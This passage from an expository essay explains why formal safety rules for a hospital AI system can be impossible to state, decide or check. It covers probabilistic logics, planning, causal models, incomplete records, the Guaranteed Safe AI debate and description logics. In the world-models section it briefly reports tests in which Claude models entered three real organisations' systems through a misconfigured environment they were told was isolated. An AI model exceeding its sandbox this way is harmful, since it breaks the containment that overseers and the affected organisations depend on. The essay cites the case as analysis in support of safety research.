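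First-order quantifiers have a far greater effect, and a probabilistic privacy rule for everyone in the hospital needs them. The hospital also has to decide whether to put them outside or inside the probability operator. If they go outside, the rule could require that for each person x and each patient y whom x doesn't treat, the chance that x sees y's record is at most 0.001. With 2,000 staff and 10,000 patients, this would allow about 20,000 wrongful disclosures on average. If they go inside, the rule limits the chance of even one wrongful disclosure in the whole hospital to 0.001.

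Martín Abadi and Joseph Halpern studied two first-order logics of probability. In the first, probabilities describe a random choice among objects, as in "at least 90 per cent of patients have a named doctor". In the second, they describe uncertainty about which of several possible worlds is the actual one, as a limit on the risk of disclosure requires. *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* (Speranski and Grefenshtein, 2026) restates their finding that validity is highly undecidable in the first logic with a single two-place predicate, such as "treats", and in the second with a single one-place predicate, such as "is on duty". Both logics can also quantify over real numbers. Speranski and Grefenshtein show that removing this ability reduces the complexity of validity but leaves both logics highly undecidable. They remain so even without addition and multiplication, because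 comparisons between probabilities can define the necessary arithmetic.

Both logics are decidable if the number of people has a fixed limit. Without one, the first logic is decidable if it has only one-place predicates and no equals sign. The second has a decidable fragment with two conditions: each probability may concern at most one unspecified person, and the first-order part must come from a decidable fragment such as the guarded one. A separate probability limit for each pair of people breaks the first condition because it concerns two unspecified people. The limit on the chance that any pair exists meets that condition because the quantifiers are inside the probability, which leaves no person unspecified.

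### Planning with incomplete information

A Markov chain describes an assistant whose behaviour is fixed. The hospital needs a Markov decision process to cover every way an assistant might behave. In this process, each state has several possible actions, each with its own transition probabilities. The process is partially observable if the assistant receives only signals about the state. For example, it may know a patient's recorded temperature but not whether the patient has an infection. The hospital might ask whether any plan cures the patient with probability above 0.9, or whether any behaviour could cause a breach with probability above 0.001.

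Both questions are undecidable if there is no time limit. The abstract of *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* names two conditions for this result, an infinite or indefinite time horizon and merely probabilistic information about the state. In the extreme case the planner sees nothing, so a plan is just a list of actions. *Chance and Mass Interpretations of Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (2025) gives the formal version, which asks whether there are actions a₁, …, aₙ, for any n, such that

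d · M(a₁) · M(a₂) · … · M(aₙ) · α > ξ

Here d lists the probabilities of the starting states, M(a) is the table of transition probabilities for action a, α marks the target states with 1 and the others with 0, and ξ is the threshold.

The problem is hard because a probability can store an unlimited amount of information, even when there are only two states. Let p be the probability of being in the second state. Suppose action 0 changes p to p/2 and action 1 changes it to p/2 + 1/2. Starting from p = 0, the actions 1, 0, 1 produce 1/2, then 1/4, then 5/8. In binary, 5/8 is 0.101, so the digits record the actions, latest first. For every program M, one can construct a larger process that uses such probabilities to test whether a list of actions spells out a correct run of M. Some list then gives a probability above the threshold exactly when M stops.

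*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) points out that the question remains undecidable even though real controllers have finite memory. A controller with finite memory can follow any finite list of actions, but there is no limit on how much memory the best controller needs. The blind planning problem is easier when success must be certain. An algorithm using polynomial memory can decide whether some finite list of actions succeeds with probability exactly 1, but it is undecidable whether lists can come arbitrarily close to 1.

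A finite horizon removes the undecidability, because k actions over n steps allow only kⁿ lists of actions, and a program can calculate the probability of success for each. If the planner receives signals, a plan must specify an action for every possible sequence of signals, but the number of plans is still finite. The number of plans grows very quickly with the horizon, and even without signals, ten actions over 20 steps give 10²⁰ lists.

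For a safety limit, the hospital can often avoid the search. It can instead calculate the highest probability of a breach for an imaginary assistant that always knows the exact state. This calculation takes polynomial time for a finite process, even without a horizon. If the result is at most 0.001, no assistant with less information can exceed that limit. The method may reject a safe design, because an assistant that cannot identify the dangerous moments may be unable to exploit them. Once the hospital has chosen a controller with finite memory, the controller and its surroundings form a Markov chain, so the PCTL check applies.

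### Interventions and counterfactuals

Suppose the assistant alerts a nurse when a patient seems to be getting worse. One patient in five is severely ill. The assistant raises an alert for 90 per cent of severely ill patients and 10 per cent of the others. A severely ill patient has a 50 per cent chance of deteriorating without an alert and a 25 per cent chance with one, and the others never deteriorate. If the assistant raised an alert for every patient, 5 per cent of all patients would deteriorate, compared with 10 per cent if it raised none. Yet among patients with an alert, about 17 per cent deteriorate (0.045 / 0.26), compared with about 1.4 per cent of patients without one (0.01 / 0.74). The alerts look harmful in this comparison because the assistant mostly raises them for people who are already very ill.

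A structural causal model makes the difference precise. It has hidden variables with a probability distribution, and observed variables in a fixed order. A function calculates each observed variable from the hidden variables and the observed variables before it. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant. Judea Pearl's notation do(Alert = yes) stands for a model where every patient gets an alert, however ill they are. The rates of 17 and 1.4 per cent are conditional probabilities in the original model, while 5 and 10 per cent are probabilities after an intervention.

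A counterfactual compares what happened with what would have happened to the same patient, which means keeping the hidden variables unchanged while intervening. If a severely ill patient had no alert and deteriorated, what is the chance that an alert would have prevented it? Here are two models for severely ill patients:

| Type of patient | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorates with or without an alert | 25% | 0% |
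| Deteriorates only without an alert | 25% | 50% |
| Deteriorates only with an alert | 0% | 25% |
| Never deteriorates | 50% | 25% |

In both models, half of these patients deteriorate without an alert and a quarter with one, so no randomised trial of alerts could distinguish the models. But if a patient deteriorated without an alert, the chance that an alert would have saved them is 1/2 in model 1 and 1 in model 2. So a rule based on a counterfactual definition of harm, which forbids the assistant to leave anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been, depends on facts that experiments may not reveal.

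A program can nevertheless decide whether such rules are consistent, meaning whether some structural causal model satisfies a given combination of inequalities between probabilities. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (Dörfler, van der Zander and colleagues, 2024) collects the results for all three levels. A "compact total" is a sum over all values of a variable, written with one symbol instead of term by term.

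| Allowed in the inequalities | Observation | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of probabilities | NP | NP | NP |
| Sums and products | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ | ∃ℝ |
| Sums and compact totals | NP with a counting oracle | PSpace | NExpTime |
| Sums, products and compact totals | Exponential version of ∃ℝ | Exponential version of ∃ℝ | Exponential version of ∃ℝ |

Each problem in the table is complete for the class shown. Without compact totals, counterfactual rules are in the same class as plain statements about probability. Compact totals raise the complexity because a total over m two-valued variables abbreviates 2ᵐ terms. *The Hardness of Reasoning about Probabilities and Causality* (2023) established the first two entries of the bottom row, and Dörfler and colleagues later added the third. Every problem in the table can be solved with exponential memory.

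These results assume finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values. The hidden variables may be infinite or continuous. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) cites a proof that finite hidden variables can always replace them. As the table of patient types shows, a patient's physiology, however complicated, can affect these rules only by determining whether the patient deteriorates with an alert and whether the patient deteriorates without one, which leaves four types. For linear counterfactual rules, the paper gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of the rules once the numbers of variables and values are fixed.

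The hospital can meet the assumption by dividing drug levels into bands and following one patient over a set number of hours. The fixed order of variables also rules out feedback. If alerts affect nurses and nurses affect later alerts, the model needs separate variables for each hour. A causal rule for any number of patients, or for an unlimited period, falls outside these results.

### Independence between variables

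Unlimited numbers of values cause trouble even for a very simple kind of statement. Suppose the hospital requires that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the assistant's advice be independent of nationality. In general, X and Y are independent given Z if, for all values x, y and z,

P(x, y, z) × P(z) = P(x, z) × P(y, z)

The implication problem is to decide whether a list of conditional independence statements guarantees another one. For example, if advice is independent of nationality given diagnosis, and diagnosis is independent of nationality, then advice is independent of nationality overall. But independence overall does not guarantee independence given a third variable. Let X and Y be two fair coin tosses, and let Z record whether they match. X and Y are independent, but anyone who knows Z can work out Y from X.

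The conditional independence implication problem is decidable if every variable has a known maximum number of values, because each statement is then a set of polynomial equations in finitely many probabilities. But Makowski (2024), in *On the Complexity of the Conditional Independence Implication Problem With Bounded Cardinalities*, proved that finding a counterexample is at least as hard as any problem in NExpTime, even when all variables are two-valued. The best known method needs exponential memory.

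If the variables may take any finite number of values, a program can still find every false implication by trying larger and larger numbers. Cheuk Ting Li and, independently, Lukas Kühne and Geva Yashfe proved that no algorithm decides the general problem. Therefore, no program can confirm every true implication.

Li's proof uses independence statements to constrain how many values variables have. The statement that X is independent of itself given Y means that Y determines X. Suppose that three variables are pairwise independent and any two determine the third, as with the two coins and whether they match. Makowski shows that all three variables then have the same number of values, and that each variable's values are equally likely. Li uses such conditions to build statements that force the values of the variables to form a grid, with a tile in each cell and rules about which tiles may be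 neighbours. Such grids can represent the run of a program, as in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem.

Restricting the statements does not easily restore decidability. *The Undecidability of Conditional Affine Information Inequalities and Conditional Independence Implication* (2021) proves that the implication problem is undecidable when one variable is a fair coin and the others are unrestricted. According to *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (2024), the problem remains undecidable even if all variables have the same number of equally likely values and three independent variables determine all the others. Diagnosis and nationality come from fixed lists, so the hospital can set a maximum number of values for each. If it wants an implication to hold for free-text messages of any length, no such maximum exists.

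## Facts missing from the record

A program can apply a rule to a patient only if it has the facts that the rule mentions, and hospital records have gaps. Suppose a doctor wants the assistant to pass on an instruction to give a patient penicillin. The hospital requires that if the assistant passes on an instruction to give patient x drug y, then x is not allergic to y:

∀x ∀y (Instructs(x, y) → ¬Allergic(x, y))

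This patient's record lists no allergies. May the assistant pass on the instruction?

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, described two conventions for handling facts missing from the record. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement that does not follow from the record is treated as false. Under the open-world assumption, it is treated as unknown unless the record rules it out. First-order logic makes the open-world assumption, as *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) points out.

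Either convention can endanger the patient. A closed-world program that finds no allergy on record answers yes, which could be fatal if the patient arrived unconscious and nobody asked about allergies. An open-world program answers "unknown", because it cannot prove that the patient isn't allergic. Hospitals mostly record allergies and not their absence, so an assistant that waits for proof will withhold penicillin from almost everyone, including patients who will die without it. An assistant that gives penicillin unless it can prove an allergy makes the same mistake as the closed-world program.

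Reiter's example of a good use for the closed-world assumption is an airline database. If it has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, there is no such connection. Listing every negative fact would be impractical because negative facts far outnumber positive ones. A hospital with 10,000 patients and 1,000 drugs would need an entry for each of ten million possible allergies. But Reiter warns that leaving out negative facts presumes total knowledge of the subject. An airline has this knowledge of its flights because it schedules them, but a hospital has to find out about its patients' allergies.

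A program can mix the two conventions. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes partial closed-world assumptions, which treat some parts of a database as complete and others as open. The hospital could treat the allergy list as complete only for patients whom a nurse has asked. The program would then answer "unknown" for everyone else, and a doctor could decide whether the risk is worth taking.

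### Certain answers and reasoning by cases

An answer is certain if it is true in every situation compatible with the record. Suppose a paramedic gave a patient either ibuprofen or naproxen, and the handwritten note is too smudged to tell which. Both are anti-inflammatory drugs, and the hospital forbids a second anti-inflammatory on the same day. We can't be certain which drug the patient had, but it is certain that the patient had an anti-inflammatory. A program that looks up each drug separately finds neither and allows another anti-inflammatory. To get the right answer, it has to check both cases and find that the rule forbids another anti-inflammatory in each.

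Levesque and Brachman (1985) contrast complete and incomplete records in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*. A standard database can store "the patient had ibuprofen" but not "the patient had ibuprofen or naproxen", so a program can answer questions by looking up entries and counting them. First-order logic can express both statements. They argue that, in a domain with finitely many objects, the expressive power of first-order logic determines "not so much what can be said, but what can be left unsaid".

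A program can answer questions by lookup alone only if the record lists the facts themselves. Otherwise, it may have to work through many cases. Brachman and Levesque (2005) calculate that n either/or statements can produce 2ⁿ cases, so 30 could produce more than a billion. Even a record that settles every question may need this work. For example, "p or q", "not-p or q" and "not-p or not-q" together imply that p is false and q is true, but a program has to combine the three statements to find this out.

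The closed-world assumption contradicts the smudged note. Neither "had ibuprofen" nor "had naproxen" follows from the record, so the assumption makes both false, but according to the note at least one is true. Reiter proved that this cannot happen if the record is consistent and contains only Horn rules, which cannot have an "or" in their conclusion as this note does.

Ordinary database software can also return wrong answers when a field is blank. *Coping with Incomplete Data* (Console, Guagliardo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bookshop with three orders and two payments, the second of which has no order number. In SQL, the standard database language, a query for customers without a paid order returns the second customer, who may well have paid for one. Another query is for customers who made a payment whose order number is or is not "o2". Every payment meets this condition,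 but SQL omits the second customer because it does not reason by cases.

Computing certain answers is coNP-hard for standard database queries, even if blank fields are the only gaps. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which counterexamples, rather than solutions, can be checked quickly. When no answer is certain, *Querying Incomplete Data* (2023) offers "best answers", for which no alternative is true in more of the possible situations. A best answer may be good enough for a library search, but relying on one to decide whether someone has an allergy would be guessing.

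A program can check any first-order rule against a complete record, but if whole facts may be missing, whether an answer is certain can be undecidable. Under the open-world assumption, an answer is certain exactly when no model satisfies both the record and the answer's negation. Checking this is a satisfiability problem, which is undecidable for first-order logic as a whole. *Queries with Guarded Negation (full version)* (2012) studies a restricted query language for which the problem is decidable. Allowing unrestricted "not equal" makes it undecidable again, even for some fixed queries. The hospital might want "not equal" to state that no patient has two different blood groups.

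### People the system cannot name

Records can also omit people. Suppose a patient has an infectious disease, and the assistant must warn everyone affected:

∀x (Affected(x) → Warned(x))

A nurse has recorded that the patient lives with a child, who is therefore affected, but not the child's name. The assistant has not warned anyone yet. If the hospital asks whether the assistant still has to warn anyone, the answer is certainly yes, but a list of the people to warn will omit the child. *Conjunctive Query Containment and Answering under Description Logics Constraints* gives the usual definition, by which certain answers contain only names that appear in the database. An assistant that warns only the people on the list will therefore break the rule without detecting it.

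Databases usually avoid the problem by assuming that only the individuals they name exist. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, calls this the domain closure assumption and distinguishes it from the closed-world assumption, which concerns missing facts. He also lists a unique name assumption, that different names belong to different individuals. Without these assumptions, a program cannot count people reliably. Brachman and Levesque point out that a record with one name may describe a world with five individuals.

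The assistant can't warn the child until someone finds out who the child is, and more computing power won't help with that. A faster computer helps when the only difficulty is the number of people, as in checking all the hospital's pairs of staff and patients. The word "everyone" isn't the obstacle, since the proofs about access rules covered hospitals of every size without naming anybody. The privacy rule is easier to enforce because anyone who wants to see a record has to ask for it, so every person the filter might have to refuse sends it a request, whereas people affected by an infection may never contact the hospital.

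### Conclusions that a new fact can overturn

Doctors often reason by default. For example, they assume that a patient has no allergy unless there is some sign of one. If the assistant concludes this about a patient and his sister later reports that penicillin once stopped his breathing, the assistant must withdraw its conclusion.

Ordinary logic does not allow this. A new premise can only rule out some of the situations in which the old ones are true, so everything that followed before still follows. If the assistant has stored "not allergic" as a premise, the sister's report contradicts it, and every statement follows from a contradiction, including that penicillin is safe.

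A logic is non-monotonic if a new premise can cancel a conclusion. The closed-world assumption is a non-monotonic default, and Reiter considered it by far the hardest of his three database assumptions to formalise. Circumscription, a non-monotonic method devised by John McCarthy, seemed to him to capture it correctly.

Levesque and Brachman report that, according to the best formal accounts of their time, reasoning with defaults is even harder than reasoning without them, although defaults look like a way to save effort. One reason is that a default applies only if the record does not imply an exception. The program must therefore confirm that no proof of an allergy exists, and for full first-order logic no algorithm can confirm this in every case where it is true. Reasoning in first-order logic is thus no longer even semi-decidable once defaults are added.

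In a decidable logic, a program can check whether the record implies a fact, but defaults may conflict. For example, a default might be that a patient has not had a drug unless the record implies it, while a smudged note shows that the patient had either ibuprofen or naproxen. If the program applies the default to ibuprofen first, it concludes that the patient did not have ibuprofen and so must have had naproxen. If it starts with naproxen, it concludes that the patient had ibuprofen. Thirty such notes lead to more than a billion possible sets of conclusions.

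It is safer to fill the gap before acting, because a dose can't be taken back even if the assistant later withdraws the conclusion behind it. De Giacomo and Levesque show in *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning* that a simple procedure designed for complete records can give correct answers if the system receives the right information at the right time. The hospital could require the assistant to obtain an answer about allergies before it handles any prescription, but this does not help when a patient arrives unconscious and alone.

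### Dickson's argument about world models

The same difficulty affects guarantees about the physical world. In Guaranteed Safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues propose proving that a system is safe relative to a world model. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that the hardest part is getting the model and the data about its starting state, rather than the proof. Nora Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), quotes his main points.

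Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had a formal guarantee that bugs would not make its landing software fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself, or a defective transistor in the computer. To extend it to the physical world, they would have needed an accurate model of everything relevant and detailed measurements of the initial state. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving theorems, but saw much less evidence that it would help with modelling. At best, he expected guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. He did not expect proof that a drone will never harm anyone or that a chatbot will never misinform anyone.

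Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. If the model only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees, nobody needs to know the exact temperature. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, which allows everything the real system might do and possibly more. A proof then holds in every situation the model allows, just as a certain answer holds in every situation compatible with a record, so it doesn't require complete initial data.

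Ammann's main example is a new virus. Dickson thought that predicting its effects would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann instead proposes checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus enter a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. She acknowledges that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This answers the claim that a guarantee needs complete data, but the model must still be true and narrow enough to be useful. The hospital could treat every patient as possibly allergic to everything. This overapproximation is sound and needs no data, but the assistant could then never pass on a prescription. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, told Ammann that it was "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations were feasible, and called the proposal "vaporware". Another commenter found this unfair because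 the paper was less than a year old and funded projects were under way to test it.

Hatfield-Dodds also objected to Ammann's plan to monitor the system and switch to a safer mode if the world departs from the model. He thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model, and a monitor can reveal that the model is wrong. However, the monitor may reveal the error too late, or its sensors may be unable to detect it.

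Other defenders narrowed the claim. Martinez Suñe pointed out that a specification can limit the probability of harm without requiring a failure rate of zero, though such a limit also depends on the model. Steve Omohundro explained that under his proposal for DNA synthesis machines, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would make only those, so no program would have to predict which sequences are harmful. The proof then needs no model of the human body, but it protects people only if the board chose correctly.

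Ammann herself does not recommend the approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, or for problems that depend on what particular people do. By that standard, the hospital could seek a guarantee for the dose-limiting filter but not for the assistant's conversations with relatives.

Later work supports Dickson on the central point. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that no proof within a model can show that the model includes every condition that matters, and that adding detail to the model doesn't solve this problem. They make an exception for strictly bounded problems, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where a model can cover all 65,536 pairs of inputs. Even that model leaves out heat and power consumption.

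They also describe security tests in which Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. A flawless proof that assumed isolation could still have failed to protect those organisations. Better average predictions are not enough to prevent such failures, because errors in observations or in the model's state can still lead to unsafe decisions (Yu, 2026, *Towards Safe World Models*).

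Ammann now directs a £59 million programme on these methods at ARIA, a British research funding agency. In the programme's 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. This is close to Dickson's diagnosis. The programme has cancelled a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to the difficulty of modelling the world.

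### Three ways a rule can fail

A logic may be unable to state a rule. First-order logic, for example, cannot define authority that someone actually passed on through a chain of delegation. Even when a logic can state the rules, there may be no algorithm for answering a question about them, such as whether a set of probabilistic rules in PCTL is consistent. Even when there is an algorithm, the facts that a rule depends on may be unavailable.

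Choosing a decidable logic guarantees an algorithm for checking whether rules are consistent, but it can make rules harder to state and doesn't supply facts missing from the record. The allergy rule has only universal quantifiers, so it belongs to the decidable Bernays–Schönfinkel class. An algorithm can determine whether the rule is consistent with the hospital's other rules in that class, but not whether the unconscious patient is allergic to penicillin.

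## How ontology engineering handled the tradeoff

An ontology defines the classes and relations of a field in a formal language, so that programs can reason about them. If one department records that a patient has nephrotic syndrome and another searches for patients with kidney disease, a program with a medical ontology can find the record, because the ontology classifies nephrotic syndrome as a kidney disease. Designers of ontology languages have long had to choose between a language in which people can define most of what they mean and one in which a program can always work out what follows from the definitions.

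The central inference is subsumption. One class subsumes another when every possible member of the second belongs to the first, as "clinician" subsumes "clinician who works nights". Doyle and Patil (1991) describe its uses in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*. A program that tests subsumption can place each new class in the hierarchy, detect that two people have defined the same class in different words, and reject a definition that nothing could satisfy. It can also classify queries, so a request for the area of a three-sided polygon is matched to the class "triangle" and answered with the formula stored there. Some safety rules are also statements of subsumption. The privacy rule requires that, for each patient, the class of people treating the patient subsume the class of people who see the record.

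### A small language and one more operator

Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, studied a language called FL, which has four operators:

| Operator | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AND | (AND nurse volunteer) | Nurses who are volunteers |
| SOME | (SOME patient) | Anyone with at least one patient |
| ALL | (ALL patient adult) | Anyone whose patients are all adults |
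| RESTR | (RESTR patient adult) | The relation "adult patient" |

Without RESTR, the language is called FL⁻, and testing subsumption is easy. Suppose the hospital asks whether the class

(AND ward (ALL staff clinician))

subsumes the more detailed class

(AND (AND ward (SOME patient)) (ALL staff trained) (ALL staff clinician))

The algorithm removes the inner AND from the detailed class and merges its two statements about staff into (ALL staff (AND trained clinician)). It then tries to match each part of the broader class. "Ward" matches "ward". For (ALL staff clinician), it finds the merged statement about staff and runs the same test inside it, where "clinician" matches "clinician". Every part has a match, so the answer is yes. The algorithm compares each part of one description with each part of the other, so its running time grows with the square of their length.

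With RESTR, matching part by part is no longer enough. Suppose a ward meets two conditions:

- Every team with a trainee has a supervisor.
- Every team whose trainees are all volunteers has a supervisor.

It follows that every team on the ward has a supervisor. If a team has a trainee, the condition about trainees guarantees a supervisor. If a team has no trainees, it has no trainee who isn't a volunteer, so the condition about volunteers applies. Neither condition matches the conclusion, so a program has to consider both cases. FL has no "or" and no "not", but RESTR lets a description distinguish teams with a trainee from teams without one. With n such distinctions there can be 2ⁿ cases.

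Brachman and Levesque use distinctions like this to represent the letters of propositional logic. They translate formulas into descriptions so that one formula implies another exactly when subsumption holds between the corresponding classes. Subsumption in FL is therefore co-NP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless propositional logic has one too. They call this sudden jump in difficulty a "computational cliff". It was hard to foresee because two other additions to FL⁻, counting ("at least two") and chains of relations, looked at least as likely to make subsumption intractable but did not. Together, these two additions can define a person with at least two grandchildren.

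The quadratic time for FL⁻ also depends on writing every description out in full. Ontologies name descriptions and use the names in later definitions. If each definition uses the previous one twice, the written-out length roughly doubles at every step. Borgida and Patel-Schneider, in *A Semantics and Complete Algorithm for Subsumption in the CLASSIC Description Logic*, acknowledge this problem but report that it does not arise in practice.

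### KL-ONE and the friends of one's children

KL-ONE was the first description logic system. Schmidt-Schauß (1988) showed in *Subsumption in KL-ONE is Undecidable* that no algorithm can carry out reasoning in KL-ONE. According to Baader and Lutz, people had initially believed that this reasoning took polynomial time.

The cause was a construct called a role-value map, which compares the people that two chains of relations lead to. One example defines the class of people who know all the friends of their children:

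(child ∘ friend ⊆ knows)

The chain on the left leads from a person to their children, then to the children's friends. The map requires the person to know all of those friends. A map can also use "=", which requires both chains to reach exactly the same people.

The proof uses the word problem, which is the problem of deciding whether an equation between strings of letters follows from a given list of equations. For example, aab = baa follows from ab = ba, because replacing ab with ba turns aab into aba and then into baa. Pyotr Novikov and William Boone proved in the 1950s that for some lists of equations, no algorithm can always tell whether another equation follows.

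Schmidt-Schauß treats each letter as a relation and each string as a chain of relations. An equation then becomes a role-value map, which states that two chains lead to the same people. Let C be the class of people such that the given equations hold for them and for everyone they can reach, and let D be the corresponding class for the equation being tested. If that equation follows from the given ones, one of its strings can be turned into the other by replacing substrings according to the given equations. For members of C, each replacement leaves the chain's destination unchanged, so every member of C belongs to D.

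If the equation doesn't follow, there is a counterexample whose objects are strings. Strings that the given equations make equal count as one object. Each letter leads from a string to that string with the letter added at the end. All the given equations hold everywhere in this structure, but the two chains being compared lead from the empty string to different objects. D therefore subsumes C exactly when the equation follows, so an algorithm for subsumption would solve the word problem.

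The undecidability of subsumption in KL-ONE surprised Schmidt-Schauß because subsumption was decidable, though co-NP-complete, in a very similar language. In that language, every relation leads to at most one thing, as "mother" does. Peter Patel-Schneider independently proved in *Undecidability of Subsumption in NIKL* (1989) that subsumption is also undecidable in KL-ONE's successor, NIKL.

Reasoning could be intractable even in a deliberately small language. The designers of KANDOR kept its language small so that reasoning would be fast, and believed that their polynomial-time algorithm found every subsumption. Nebel (1988) proved that a complete algorithm for KANDOR would be intractable. Borgida and Patel-Schneider recount that the program had appeared "evidently correct" for several years while it was missing inferences.

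### Whether to restrict the language

Levesque and Brachman argued in 1985 for restricting the language. They imagined a robot that calls a reasoning program to find out whether it is raining before it acts. If the program gets stuck on a hard logical question, so does the robot. Faster theorem provers would help but guarantee nothing. Stopping the program after a fixed time would guarantee a response, but it would then be very hard to specify which questions the program answers correctly. Good average performance did not reassure them either, since nobody could say what an average question was. They admitted that restricting the language is a "pseudo-solution" as well, but it at least lets people know exactly what the program computes.

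Doyle and Patil call this the restricted language thesis, and they reject it based on long experience with NIKL. They list ordinary classes that such languages could not define. "Unemployed person" needs "not", and "member of Congress" needs "or", since members are either representatives or senators. Essential hypertension is high blood pressure with none of the known causes. A person is at risk of infection if they are in contact with someone who is infected or at risk, so the definition refers to itself. The weight of a shipment is a sum over any number of items, like the hospital's dosing total.

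Users had to enter such classes as primitive predicates, which have no definition in the language. A program cannot work out that something belongs to a primitive class. If "cat" is primitive, the program will not classify something as a cat, however complete its description, unless the description includes the word "cat". Some primitives are unavoidable because few everyday words have exact definitions, but others were "fake" and could be defined in logic but not in NIKL. When researchers rewrote ABEL, a program for diagnosing acid–base and electrolyte disorders, in NIKL, the system could classify fewer than a third of the program's concepts. NIKL's designers had limited its expressive power to speed up classification, which worked for only a minority of classes.

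NIKL also accepted some statements that its classifier ignored. For example, a user could declare that "happy" and "unhappy" do not overlap and together cover all emotional states, which amounts to defining "unhappy" as "not happy". The classifier still found no difference between "unhappy" and "emotional state", so it merged the two.

Developers built their own workarounds for concepts they could not define in the language. ABEL originally shared a notion of causality, and the software that turned conclusions into English, with XPLAIN, a program that explained treatment with the heart drug digitalis. In the NIKL versions, different people encoded causality outside the language in their own ways, and the two programs were no longer compatible.

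Doyle and Patil also reject worst-case time as the measure of a reasoning system. NIKL's classifier could take exponential time, but it usually responded quickly because so many classes were primitive. A restricted language saves computing time but makes more work for the people who have to get around its restrictions. A late answer is usually still useful, and they think applications where a single failure is catastrophic are rare.

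Their alternative is a fully expressive language whose classifier may miss some inferences. Users could supply facts that the classifier cannot find, such as that a disease of part of an organ is a disease of the organ. The system would classify by current facts as well as definitions, so a disease would become "treatable" when someone discovers a treatment. It would also make reasonable guesses from typical features. Finally, it would weigh the importance of a question against the effort needed to answer it, much as a librarian might tell a reader that a search will take some time and let them decide whether to wait. This last part was more a goal than a design, since they did not propose a method for making such decisions.

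### Description logics with "not"

Ontology engineers mostly accepted that reasoning could be slow in the worst case, but required it to be decidable. Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka (1991) introduced ALC, a description logic with "and", "or", "not", "some" and "all". ALC can define an unemployed person as a person who is not employed. Satisfiability and subsumption in ALC are PSpace-complete. Each ALC description translates into two-variable first-order logic, which is also decidable.

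With "not" available, a program can test whether D subsumes C by looking for something that is in C but not in D. Most reasoners do this by building a tableau, a description of a possible example that grows step by step. To test the conclusion about supervisors, the program starts with a hypothetical ward that meets both conditions and has a team without a supervisor. That team cannot have a trainee, because every team with a trainee has a supervisor. But it must have a trainee who is not a volunteer, because otherwise the condition about volunteers would require it to have a supervisor. This is a contradiction, so no such ward exists and the conclusion follows. When a description contains "or", the program tries one option, then tries the other if the first leads to a contradiction. If an attempt succeeds, the finished example is a counterexample that people can inspect.

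There can be exponentially many attempts, but Baader and Lutz report that highly optimised tableau programs work well in practice. Researchers then extended ALC with inverse relations, counting, names for individuals and transitive relations. Some extensions restored a safe part of what KL-ONE had offered. Ian Horrocks and Ulrike Sattler proved that chains such as

disease-of ∘ part-of ⊆ disease-of

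leave an expressive description logic decidable if the relations do not affect one another in a circle. This is the principle about organs that Doyle and Patil wanted users to be able to state. Another extension lets descriptions follow a relation through any number of steps, which is enough to define being at risk of infection or holding authority that someone actually passed on. It is decidable too, but Baader and Lutz note that widely used languages leave it out because efficient reasoners are much harder to build for it.

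Suppose the hospital requires that at most five people hold a consultant's authority, including people who received it through others. This rule counts over a transitive delegation relation, which the standard expressive languages do not allow. *Complexity Results and Practical Algorithms for Logics in Knowledge Representation* explains that without this ban, satisfiability would be undecidable because descriptions could encode a tiling problem, which asks whether coloured tiles can cover an infinite grid. To build the grid, a description must ensure that going right and then up leads to the same square as going up and then right. Transitivity makes squares two steps away count as related, and a limit on the number of related squares can then force the two destinations to be the same square.

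The ban causes a problem in medicine. *On Finite and Unrestricted Query Entailment beyond SQ with Number Restrictions* (2020) points out that people there need to limit how many parts of a certain kind an organ has, and "part of" is transitive. The ban also doesn't keep every language decidable. *Concrete Domains Meet Expressive Cardinality Restrictions in Description Logics (Extended Version)* (2025) proves that a description logic with richer counting becomes undecidable once it has transitive relations, even if no numerical condition mentions them. The hospital could count only direct delegations, or limit the length of a chain and count the people at each step.

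These logics became the basis of OWL, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard ontology language. Its main version, OWL DL, is decidable. In 2009, OWL 2 added three smaller profiles in which reasoning takes less computation. The EL profile keeps "and" and "some" but leaves out "or", "all" and most uses of "not". Reasoners can classify an EL ontology in polynomial time, so the profile is suitable for medical terminologies with hundreds of thousands of classes. The QL profile lets ordinary database software answer queries, and the RL profile suits programs that apply if-then rules.

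An EL ontology can state that everyone knows all the friends of their children. EL allows a chain of relations on the left of such a statement but only a single relation on the right, so these statements cannot encode the word problem.

### Accepting missed inferences

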